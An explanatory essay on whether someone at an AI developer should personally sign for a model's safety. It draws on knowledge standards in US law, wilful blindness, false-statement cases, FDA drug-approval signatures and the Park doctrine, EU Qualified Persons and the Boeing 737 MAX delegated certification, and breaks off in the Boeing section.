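# Personal sign-off on AI safety: who certifies, and what they must know

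## What a safety sign-off is and what its signer must know

A safety sign-off is a signed statement by a named person that a product, design or system meets a safety requirement. Licensed engineers sign building plans, company officers sign applications to sell drugs, and inspectors sign for lifts and aircraft. Chief executives sign similar statements about company accounts. In many of these fields, a signer who makes a false statement can be fined, lose their licence or go to prison, whatever happens to the company. Lawmakers have begun to consider whether someone at an AI developer should sign in the same way for a powerful model.

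A safety certificate is the signed document, whether its signatory declares a system safe or only vouches for the tests and safeguards it describes. The signatory is the individual who signs, not the company or agency they work for. The knowledge standard is what a court must find about the signatory's state of mind, or lack of care, before it can hold them liable for a false certificate. Much of the disagreement about sign-off laws is about whether this standard should cover only signatories who lied, or also those who had doubts and signed anyway, or even those who had no doubts but should have.

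Companies are already liable for dangerous products and for false statements to regulators, so the case for requiring a personal signature depends on what it adds. Knowledge inside a company is scattered. For example, an engineer may have seen a failed test and a manager may have read a complaint, while the executive who approves the release has seen only a slide that mentions neither. A prosecutor who must prove that someone knew of the danger may then find that no one person did. A signature requirement names one person in advance and gives them a reason to ask the engineer and the manager what they know. Under some knowledge standards, however, it gives the signer a reason to avoid asking.

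A sign-off also forces a decision at a fixed moment. Large organisations can drift into a release, with each team assuming that another would have objected, and requiring a signature interrupts this. The sign-off leaves a record too. Courts infer what people knew from what they did and wrote, so a dated page with a name and exact words on it is useful evidence. None of this works well if the signatory is a junior employee who can neither see the test results nor stop the release.

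### Facts, procedure and safety

A lift inspector could sign any of these sentences:

- The brake lining is 6 mm thick.
- I tested the brake at full load on 3 March, by the manufacturer's method.
- This lift is safe to carry passengers.

The thickness of the lining is a fact about the lift that anyone with a gauge can check. The sentence about the test is a claim about procedure, and the inspector can hardly get it wrong by accident, since it describes what she did that morning. Safety is a judgement that depends on how much risk is tolerable and how the lift will behave in untested conditions. Later events may not show whether that judgement was sound, because a lift can fail a week after an inspector reasonably called it safe, and a dangerous one can run for years.

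So the statement passengers care about most is the hardest for a court to find false. A false claim to have run a test is easier to expose, but even a lift that passes the test may be dangerous if the manufacturer's method misses the fault. That risk depends on how good the tests are. Lift inspectors have long experience of which tests predict failure. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have far less, so a true statement that they ran every prescribed test is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

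### Four knowledge standards

American lawyers often take their definitions from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but it influenced the culpability provisions of the twenty-five states that England (2022) reviews in *Stated Culpability Requirements*.

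Under the Code a person acts knowingly when they are aware that the relevant circumstance exists. For a false certificate, the circumstance is that the statement is false. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it is false, and when doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person should be aware of such a risk and is not. Here too the Code demands a gross deviation, this time from the care of a reasonable person, which makes its negligence harder to prove than the ordinary civil kind. In a civil suit it is generally enough that a reasonably careful signatory would have found the error, and that is what "negligent" means from here on. (The Code also has a standard above knowledge, acting purposely. Few signatories want their certificate to be false, and any who do will satisfy the knowing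 standard too.)

Strict liability requires no particular state of mind, so the Code covers it separately from section 2.02, in section 2.05, under the name "absolute liability". The Code reserves it mainly for violations, its lowest grade of offence, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose liability without fault. Under strict liability, a signatory is responsible for a false statement however careful they were.

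Under the Code's default rules, a sign-off law that names no mental state requires at least recklessness. If the law uses "knowingly" once, without separating the elements of the offence, the word normally applies to all of them, so someone violates a ban on knowingly signing a false certificate only if they know the certificate is false. The signatory generally need not know that false certification is an offence.

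Now suppose the inspector skips the brake test and signs a statement that the brake will hold a full load. The brake is defective and won't hold it. Her liability depends on her state of mind, as the first three rows below show. For comparison, the last row covers an inspector who did the test.

| The inspector | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the brake fail last week, and signs anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
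| Has heard that the lift slides past its floors, suspects the brake, and signs anyway | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Suspects nothing, and skips the test because the brake passed last year | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Does the test properly, but it misses the defect | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

If the certificate instead reads "I tested the brake," every inspector who skipped the test has signed something she knew was false, and the court need not ask what she thought about the brake. A legislature that is unwilling to punish carelessness can therefore get some of the same effect by making people certify what they did. This works best for signatories who do the work themselves. A chief executive who certifies that the company's inspectors ran the test, without knowing that one of them skipped it, has not lied and has at most been careless.

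Recklessness is the hardest of these words to pin down, because lawyers use it in two ways. The Code's version requires awareness of the risk. Some civil rules also count a risk so obvious that the person should have known of it. The Supreme Court recognised this objective form in Farmer v. Brennan (1994), a case about prison officials, and distinguished it from actual awareness. Suppose the logbook beside the lift machinery contains forty complaints about the brake and the inspector never opens it. Under the Code, a prosecutor has to show that the risk crossed her mind, and the fact that she never opened the logbook suggests that it did not. Under the civil version, the forty complaints may be enough to make her reckless. The civil version still requires more than negligence. If the logbook held a single vague complaint on page nine, a careful inspector would perhaps have found it, but the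 risk would not be obvious enough to make missing it reckless. When a statute uses "reckless" without defining it, the courts must choose between the two meanings, and their choice may decide the case of a signatory who was unaware of a risk because they never asked about it.

### Wilful blindness

Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness to keep people from evading a knowing standard by arranging not to know. The doctrine's modern federal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011).

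SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a home fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether it was free to sell the design, but did not tell him it was a copy. The attorney missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter reporting that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, a claim that requires the defendant to know that the induced acts are infringing. Pentalpha replied that it had not known of the patent.

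The justices held, by eight votes to one, that wilful blindness could substitute for knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found this test too loose, since a known risk may fall short of a high probability and indifference requires no active effort. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Alito could not see why its president would have withheld information from the attorney "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

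The attorney's letter resembles a safety certificate. As far as the case reveals, he signed it honestly, but it was worth little because his client had controlled what he would see. A signatory whose company hides bad test results is in the same position, and the question then is whether the people who hid them were wilfully blind. Alito supported the doctrine with an older case about certification, Spurr v. United States (1899), which concerned a statute against bank officers wilfully certifying cheques drawn on accounts without enough money. The Court said an officer would violate the statute if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money was there.

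Each half of the fryer test could let the lift inspector avoid a finding of wilful blindness. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the brake is bad, she does not believe in a high probability, so she can skip testing it without being wilfully blind, though she may well be reckless. If she thinks the brake is probably bad and leaves it untested, a court has to decide whether an omission can be a deliberate action. Alito's demand for active efforts suggests that it cannot. But one of the appeals-court rulings he listed in support of the test counts ignorance as deliberate when a person on notice of likely crime "intentionally failed to investigate", so a court could decide either way. The *Model Penal Code* avoids the problem. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, even if she did nothing to avoid confirming it,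 unless she actually believes that the fact does not exist.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute because two states of mind seem equally blameworthy to them. He also doubted that the two always are equally blameworthy, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as guilty as one who knowingly procures the lie. He thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury can treat efforts to avoid confirming a fact as evidence that the person already knew it. That is a fair point about Pentalpha, which may well have known, but it helps less with a signatory who deliberately stayed ignorant. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) pointed out that the Court had never before let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge,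 and that the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### "Knowing" in the False Claims Act

A legislature can also define knowledge more broadly in the statute. The False Claims Act lets the US government, and private parties suing in its name, recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government payment. Its definition of "knowingly" in the U.S. Code (2010) covers actual knowledge that information is false, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true, and requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. Liability is civil, normally three times the government's loss plus a penalty. A sign-off bill that punishes only "knowing" falsehood may therefore also cover recklessness, depending on how the bill defines the word.

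One clause of the Act covers people authorized to certify that the government has received property. Such a person is liable if, intending to defraud the government, they issue the receipt "without completely knowing that the information on the receipt is true". A signer who intends fraud is therefore liable even if they were merely unsure of the facts.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court settled whose beliefs matter under the Act. Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes, often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The plaintiffs alleged that two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, offered discounts for years while reporting their higher retail prices. They had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to keep regulators from finding out. The appeals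 court still ruled for the companies, because "usual and customary" was ambiguous and their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of it. In that court's view, it didn't matter whether anyone at the companies had held that reading at the time. The justices unanimously set the rulings aside. The test is what the defendant thought when submitting the claim, not what another person might reasonably have thought or what the defendant came to think later.

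Safety certificates are likely to contain many phrases as open to interpretation as "usual and customary", including "adequate safeguards". Under a statute with the same definition, a signatory who privately thought the safeguards inadequate could not escape liability just because a lawyer later found a reasonable reading of "adequate" that made the certificate true. The date beside the signature helps by fixing the time at which the signatory's belief counts. The rule also protects a signatory who sincerely held a foolish belief, because that person did not have actual knowledge that the certificate was false. The justices did not need to decide whether a glaring risk could still make such a signatory reckless, because the pharmacies were accused of actually believing that their prices were wrong.

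Deliberate ignorance under the Act is also easier to show than wilful blindness in the fryer case. The defendant must intentionally avoid checking the statement, but need only be aware of a substantial risk that it is false, not a high probability. The inspector who has a one-in-five suspicion and deliberately avoids checking the brake is not wilfully blind under the fryer test, but could easily be liable under the False Claims Act. A plaintiff might not have to prove that she avoided it deliberately, because signing in conscious disregard of the risk is enough.

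### Signed opinions and literal truths

All of this assumes that the signatory has made a false statement. But someone who writes "I believe this system is safe" has expressed an opinion, and a wrong opinion is not obviously a false statement.

The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, sold shares to the public. In its registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue the company, directors, underwriters and certain other individuals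 over an untrue statement of material fact or a misleading omission, without proving intent to deceive.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court (2015), held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. A speaker who says "I believe" allows that she may be wrong, but she also asserts that she holds the belief, so the statement is false if she does not. A statement of opinion is also false if it contains a false fact. Kagan's example is a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture available because they use a patented technology, when they do not.

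Kagan then made the point that matters most for safety certificates, which is that a reasonable reader may take a statement of opinion to imply something about the inquiry behind it. A company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors even if it sincerely holds that belief. It need not disclose every contrary fact. If one junior attorney had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, leaving out the junior attorney's doubts does not make the opinion misleading. Readers can infer more from a formal filing than from a casual remark, and more when the speaker has special knowledge that they lack. Kagan found the same principles in the common law of misrepresentation.

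A signed safety opinion is a formal statement by someone who knows things the public does not. On Kagan's reasoning, an inspector who writes "I believe this lift is safe" implies that she inspected it in something like the usual way. If she skipped the brake test and did not mention it, her sincerity may not protect her. Nor would sincerity protect an executive who believed a system was safe and signed over the unanimous objection of the engineers who had tested it.

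That protection for the reader depends on a statute that covers misleading omissions, and many false-statement laws do not. Patrick Thompson borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, he received an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed it, telling the collection agent he thought he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under a statute against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the bank's loans. The lower courts upheld the verdict, reasoning that his statements were at least misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), because "false" means not true and a misleading statement can be true. For example, a surgeon misleads a patient by truthfully saying "I've done a hundred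 of these surgeries" without mentioning that 99 of those patients died.

The ruling concerned one statute, but the law firm Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* suggests that it could affect cases under similar criminal laws. An inspector who writes that the brake passed its test in January, knowing that it failed in March, might then have committed no offence. She could still be convicted, because courts judge falsity in context. Alito, concurring, gave the example of a child who has eaten twelve cookies and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says "I ate three." Her answer is false because in that setting it means she ate only three. The justices sent Thompson's case back for the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find his statements false in that way.

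Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him whether he borrowed $269,000. The drafter of a certificate form can ask a similarly direct question. "Has the brake failed any test in the past twelve months?" leaves the inspector much less room to mislead than a blank space headed "test results". Alternatively, legislators can add the words "or misleading" to the offence, as Congress has done in many other statutes.

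## Drug approval: the application signature and the accountable executive

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Several people sign statements during the process, nearly all about facts or procedure. The company must argue in its application that the drug's benefits exceed its risks, but the FDA decides whether it is safe enough to sell. Separately, under the statute that the FDA enforces, an executive can be guilty of a crime because their company shipped a bad drug, even if they did not sign anything or know about the problem.

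### From the clinic to the application form

The first signature comes from the investigator, usually a doctor, who will run a trial of an unapproved drug at a particular hospital or clinic. Before the trial, the investigator signs Form FDA 1572, the Statement of Investigator. ACRP's *Revisiting the Form FDA 1572* (2019) explains that the signature legally commits the investigator to conduct or supervise the trial. The investigator also promises to follow the protocol, report adverse events and keep accurate records.

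Most of these are promises about the future, so an investigator who meant to supervise closely and then got busy has not signed a false statement. The FDA can still bar investigators from running trials if they repeatedly or deliberately break the rules. A false account of something that has already happened is easier to prosecute. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) describes an investigator for a Florida research company who falsely claimed to have been present at every patient visit in two asthma trials. He pleaded guilty to making false statements to the FDA, and in June 2025 a court sentenced him to three years of supervised release and a $10,000 fine.

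After the trials, the company applies for approval. The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the federal rules for new drug applications, requires the application to include reports of every study of the drug that the company sponsored, and any other pertinent information the company has obtained from any source. The applicant, or its "attorney, agent, or other authorized official", must sign. The company can therefore choose who signs, and that person need not be the chief executive or anyone who worked on the trials.

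The person who signs Form FDA 356h, the drug application form, certifies that the data in the submission "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate "to the best of my knowledge". The wording does not specify who reviewed the data. That is realistic, since no one person could check everything in a large application, but it allows a signatory who has read almost none of it to sign honestly. The form carries a warning below the certification that a wilfully false statement is a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code.

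Section 1001 is the general federal offence of lying to the government. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", faces up to five years in prison. The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that "wilfully" requires the defendant to have known that the conduct was unlawful. This is a demanding version of the knowing standard, and the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" makes a conviction harder still, because a signatory who asked nobody about the data knows very little that could contradict the statement. Prosecutors would have to prove wilful blindness, which requires more than a lack of curiosity.

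The applicant must also certify that it did not and will not use the services of anyone whom the FDA has debarred, meaning banned from working for drug applicants. In its filing checklist for new drug applications, the FDA tells reviewers that the applicant may not use the same qualifier, "to the best of my knowledge", in this certification. The difference makes sense because a company can check the names of its staff and contractors against a public list, but it can't look up whether a laboratory technician invented a number. Debarment is also a serious personal sanction, since a person convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval of a drug is permanently banned from working for drug applicants.

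FDA medical device forms include two promises that a new drug's signatory does not make on Form 356h. For some devices, the *Premarket Notification Class III Certification and Summary* requires signatories to certify that they have "conducted a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" about reported safety problems. They then vouch for the summary of those problems to the best of their knowledge. This certification creates a duty to inquire, and a signatory who made no search has lied about their own conduct. The more general *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement* includes the promise that "no material fact has been omitted", which covers statements that are literally true but misleading.

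After a bribery scandal in the generic drug industry, Congress passed a law in 1992 with civil penalties for anyone who "knowingly" makes a false statement of material fact in connection with a generic application. The provision is in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section on drugs. For this purpose, the drug statute defines "knowingly" about as broadly as the False Claims Act does, so recklessness is enough. Oddly, this broader standard doesn't apply to people who sign new drug applications, most likely because Congress was responding to a scandal about generics.

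### Dotterweich and Park

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bans the shipment of adulterated or misbranded drugs between states. Roughly, a drug is adulterated if it is contaminated, below standard or made under bad conditions, and misbranded if its labelling is false, misleading or incomplete. A violation is a misdemeanour carrying up to a year in prison, and prosecutors need not prove intent. If the defendant acted with "intent to defraud or mislead", the violation is a felony carrying up to three years.

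Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he meant to break the law or took part in the shipments. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress had placed the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", since customers could do nothing to protect themselves. The justices declined to define who stood in such a relation and left that to juries and the good sense of prosecutors.

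United States v. Park (1975) filled some of the gap. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to Park about both. Park consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in 1972, conditions had improved but there were still rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, lost, and was fined $250.

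An appeals court threw out his conviction because the government had not shown any wrongful action by Park. The Supreme Court restored it. The Federalist Society's *Restraining Park Doctrine Prosecutions* quotes the Court's statement that executives have a "duty to implement measures that will insure that violations will not occur". To convict an executive, the government must prove that the defendant's position gave them responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. It does not have to prove that they knew about the violation. Park could delegate the cleaning, but after Philadelphia he had reason to doubt that the people he relied on would get it done.

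Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine. An officer is not guilty, however, if preventing the violation was "objectively impossible". *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) gives the example of an unforeseeable natural accident that ruins a medicine in transit. This exception makes the doctrine a little milder than pure strict liability.

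An untrue certification on Form 356h is not in itself adulteration or misbranding, so an executive cannot be convicted under the Park doctrine merely because the data in an application turned out to be wrong. The FDA can withdraw its approval over any untrue statement of material fact, regardless of who was to blame, but the withdrawal affects the company. To punish a person for the signature, prosecutors generally have to prove a knowing lie under section 1001.

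The same statute does attach strict liability to one kind of signature. A dealer who receives drugs in good faith can escape the misdemeanour by producing a signed guaranty from the supplier that they are not adulterated or misbranded. Giving a false guaranty is a separate offence that also requires no intent, unless the guarantor relied on a similar guaranty from its own supplier. The guaranty is much closer to certifying that a product is sound than anything on the application form, but it is narrower than "this drug is safe" because the guarantor vouches only that the goods meet existing legal standards.

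### Purdue and the egg farmers

Fines like Park's would deter few executives, but the penalties have grown. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of the opioid OxyContin, which its staff had promoted as less addictive and open to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible corporate officers: the president, Michael Friedman, the chief lawyer, Howard Udell, and the former chief medical officer, Paul Goldenheim. They did not admit to knowing about the false claims. Each received probation and 400 hours of community service, and together they paid about $34 million.

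The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded all three from federal health programmes for 12 years. This came close to ending their careers, because companies that depend on Medicare or Medicaid cannot easily employ an excluded person. The statute allowed exclusion for a misdemeanour "relating to fraud", and the executives argued that a crime requiring no dishonesty did not qualify. In Friedman v. Sebelius (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because the conduct behind their convictions was the company's fraud. But it sent the case back to the department, which had not explained why it chose 12 years, far longer than in comparable cases. An executive who pleads guilty to a crime that requires no proof of fault may therefore face consequences that Congress designed with fraud in mind.

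United States v. DeCoster (2016) raised the question of prison. Austin DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have sickened 56,000 people. Both pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour, and the government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs on sale were contaminated. The judge still sentenced each of them to three months in prison. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow imprisonment for a crime that requires no guilty mind.

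The DeCosters lost by two votes to one, and both judges in the majority treated them as at fault. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that they had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak. Company tests had found salmonella in the barns and hens for years before it, but the company had neither tested the eggs nor diverted them from sale. Judge Raymond Gruender, concurring, thought Park itself requires negligence. Judge C. Arlen Beam dissented because he saw no finding of a guilty state of mind that could justify prison. In 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the doctrine "the law of the land", according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*.

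After DeCoster, it is debatable whether the standard is strict liability or negligence. Courts still call it strict liability, and the prosecutor does not formally have to prove carelessness. But an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and did not use it has often been careless. Daval and colleagues report that most authorities agree that the doctrine reaches negligence, while some dispute that it covers an officer who did not know of the violation. Either way, not testing the eggs did not protect the DeCosters, though it might have been their best defence if the offence had required knowledge.

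### How often prosecutors use it

Daval and colleagues searched court databases, Justice Department press releases and legal literature for Park prosecutions of drug and device executives since 2000. They found 13 prosecutions at six companies. Eleven defendants pleaded guilty, juries convicted the other two, and the longest sentence was nine months. Of the 16 largest drug-company settlements from 2000 to 2015 involving violations of the Act, only Purdue's led to a Park conviction of an executive.

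The government also applied the doctrine less strictly in the 13 cases than it could have. In ten of them, it alleged that the executive was personally involved or complicit. For example, four executives of the device company Synthes went to prison over an unapproved trial of bone cement in which patients died, and the judge found that they had known the trial was illegal and dangerous. Only the three Purdue cases rested entirely on the defendants' positions.

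The count leaves out food companies, where some of the best-known cases arose. That may be why Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* describes Park prosecutions as having been used "regularly" over the past decade. The count also leaves out cases in which prosecutors threatened a Park charge and then settled for something else. Lawyers at McGuireWoods, writing in Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2025), think this bargaining is much of the charge's purpose. In their account, prosecutors seldom charge people who lacked criminal intent, and instead use the misdemeanour as a compromise when they have evidence of a felony but would rather not take it to trial.

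The trial of two executives at the device company Acclarent, one of the 13 cases, gives some idea of how useful the misdemeanour is to prosecutors. In 2016 a jury acquitted both men of the felony fraud charges but convicted them of misdemeanours over the same marketing campaign. If the law had covered only knowing violations, they would not have been convicted.

Daval and colleagues take drug companies' frequent lawbreaking as evidence that the threat of prosecution deters too little, if at all. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, since nobody knows how often companies would break the law without the threat. They argue more convincingly that a doctrine meant to address negligent oversight does little about it if prosecutors wait for signs of intent.

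Prosecutors may now use the Park misdemeanour even less. President Trump's *Executive Order 14294* (May 2025) calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. How far the order applies here is debatable, because it mainly concerns crimes created by regulation and the Park misdemeanour is in the statute. The lawyers at Subject to Inquiry warn that the order could hurt executives, because prosecutors who cannot offer a misdemeanour plea may charge the felony. Also in 2025, the Justice Department dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had coordinated these cases. Ropes & Gray expects less consistent enforcement as prosecutors with less experience of drug law take over.

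Individual prosecutions have continued, though. In 2025 three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty to felonies after hiding a malfunction that made the company's devices understate the lead in patients' blood. The chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, according to *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. The chief operating officer received nine months of home detention. The director of quality and regulatory affairs, who admitted making false statements to the FDA, received a year's probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine. The government said that all three had knowingly misled the FDA, so prosecutors did not need the Park doctrine of liability without knowledge to convict them, although Johnson presents these as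 Park cases in *United States v. Winslow*.

### Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. Its maker, AveXis, belonged to the Swiss drug company Novartis. Someone at AveXis had manipulated data from animal tests that the company included in its application. The dates in 2019 are what matter:

- On 14 March Novartis learned of the problem, according to the FDA's account in Medicare Agent News' *Novartis' Zolgensma Crisis May Not Impact Pickup* (2019).
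- On 24 May the FDA approved the drug without knowing about it.
- On 28 June AveXis told the FDA.
- On 6 August the FDA told the public.

Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation before telling the FDA. In its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the FDA pointed out that AveXis had known about the manipulation before the approval but did not disclose it until afterwards, and raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. The FDA left the drug on the market. The manipulated data, which AveXis had used in developing its production process, were a small part of the application and did not change the FDA's favourable view of the human trials.

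No penalties followed, and Novartis announced in March 2020 that the FDA had closed the matter without further action. Novartis had replaced AveXis's chief scientific officer, who denied wrongdoing, but no individual is publicly known to have faced charges.

The signature was not much help here. AveXis filed the application in 2018, months before Novartis heard of any problem, so whoever signed Form 356h may well have believed the data. If so, the certification was honest when it was made, and the later discovery did not make it a crime. The signatory also promises to submit new safety information, but only if it may reasonably affect the warnings and similar statements in the drug's draft labelling. Altered results from a test used to develop the production process might not affect those statements. A company that amends a pending application signs the form again, but the new signature covers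 only the data in that submission.

Section 1001 covers concealment, but to prosecute anyone for the silence between March and May, prosecutors would probably have had to show that someone had a legal duty to tell the FDA sooner and knowingly hid the problem. The Park doctrine was little help to them either, since the FDA did not suggest that the vials on sale were contaminated or mislabelled. The most useful addition to the form would have been a duty to correct the certification within days if the signatory or the company learned before approval that any material data were false, which would have required someone to act in March.

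### The European Union's Qualified Person

The European Union relies on a named individual later, when each batch leaves the factory. Directive 2001/83/EC, its main law on human medicines, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. This person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and at least two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the drug's marketing authorisation. Inspectors can examine the register for at least five years. American rules give the job of approving or rejecting batches to a company's "quality control unit", so no particular person has to be responsible for it.

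The Directive also generally requires a batch imported from outside the EU to go through a full set of tests in a member state before the Qualified Person signs, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country. The EU's manufacturing guidelines allow the Qualified Person to delegate many of the checks and to rely on signed confirmations from other Qualified Persons, but they remain responsible for making sure that the checks took place. Their job is far easier than certifying an unfamiliar product, because they have a known process, a written specification and thousands of earlier batches for comparison.

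The Directive does not specify whether a Qualified Person can be punished for carelessness or only for lying. It requires member states to enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and lets them suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. Criminal penalties depend on national law. Such discipline suits carelessness better than a criminal trial does, because a regulator can stop someone from signing without proving what they were thinking.

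A Qualified Person is usually an employee of the company whose batches they might reject, and the job is worth little if the company can overrule them. France goes further than the Directive by requiring the responsible pharmacist at a drug company to hold a senior management post and to inform the national medicines agency of any dispute with the rest of management over public health rules.

Even so, a Qualified Person would probably not have caught the problem with Zolgensma. They certify that a batch matches the authorised process, and AveXis had used the manipulated data in developing that process, so each certificate could still have been true. The better safeguard in EU law is the Directive's less well-known requirement that suitably qualified experts write and sign the summaries of an application's laboratory, animal and clinical data, and set out their qualifications. A colleague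 who alters the numbers can still deceive an expert, but an expert is more likely to notice than an official whom the company has merely authorised to sign.

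## The Boeing 737 MAX: company engineers certifying for the regulator

In American aviation, company engineers can sign for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas a Qualified Person signs for the manufacturer. This arrangement is called delegated certification: a regulator lets private individuals or company staff decide on its behalf whether a design meets its rules.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly forced the nose down. By the time the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing employees. Some of them knew of a test result that might have changed the FAA's view of the software.

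### How delegation works

Part 183 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR) lets the FAA designate individuals or organisations to examine, inspect and test aircraft on its behalf. An individual designee works under the FAA's general supervision and within limits it sets. For example, a designated structural engineer may approve structural data after deciding that the data comply with the regulations.

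The approval of a new design is called a type certificate. In outline, a manufacturer obtains one like this:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate.
2. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
3. For delegated findings, a designee examines the results and signs a statement that they comply with the listed rules. Individual designees use FAA Form 8110-3 for this, and company units have a similar form.
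4. The manufacturer gives the FAA a statement certifying that it has complied with the applicable requirements, as 14 CFR 21.20 demands.
5. The FAA reviews the work and issues the certificate.

The designee certifies that particular data meet particular rules, which is narrower than certifying that the aircraft is safe. The manufacturer must provide its own statement covering the whole design, but the rule does not require the chief executive or any other particular person to sign it.

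When the FAA approved the MAX, 14 CFR 21.2 banned any "fraudulent, intentionally false, or misleading" statement in an application or compliance record. The rule covered statements that were literally true but misleading, which Thompson's statute did not. But the penalty it named was the denial or loss of an FAA certificate. To send someone to prison, prosecutors had to use section 1001 or the fraud laws, which require them to prove knowledge.

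The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years because manufacturers' engineers know their products better than its own staff can. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, known at the time as authorized representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, according to a count cited in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

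Individual designees had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the new arrangement, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. A panel of international regulators later found that this made it harder for representatives to raise concerns with the FAA.

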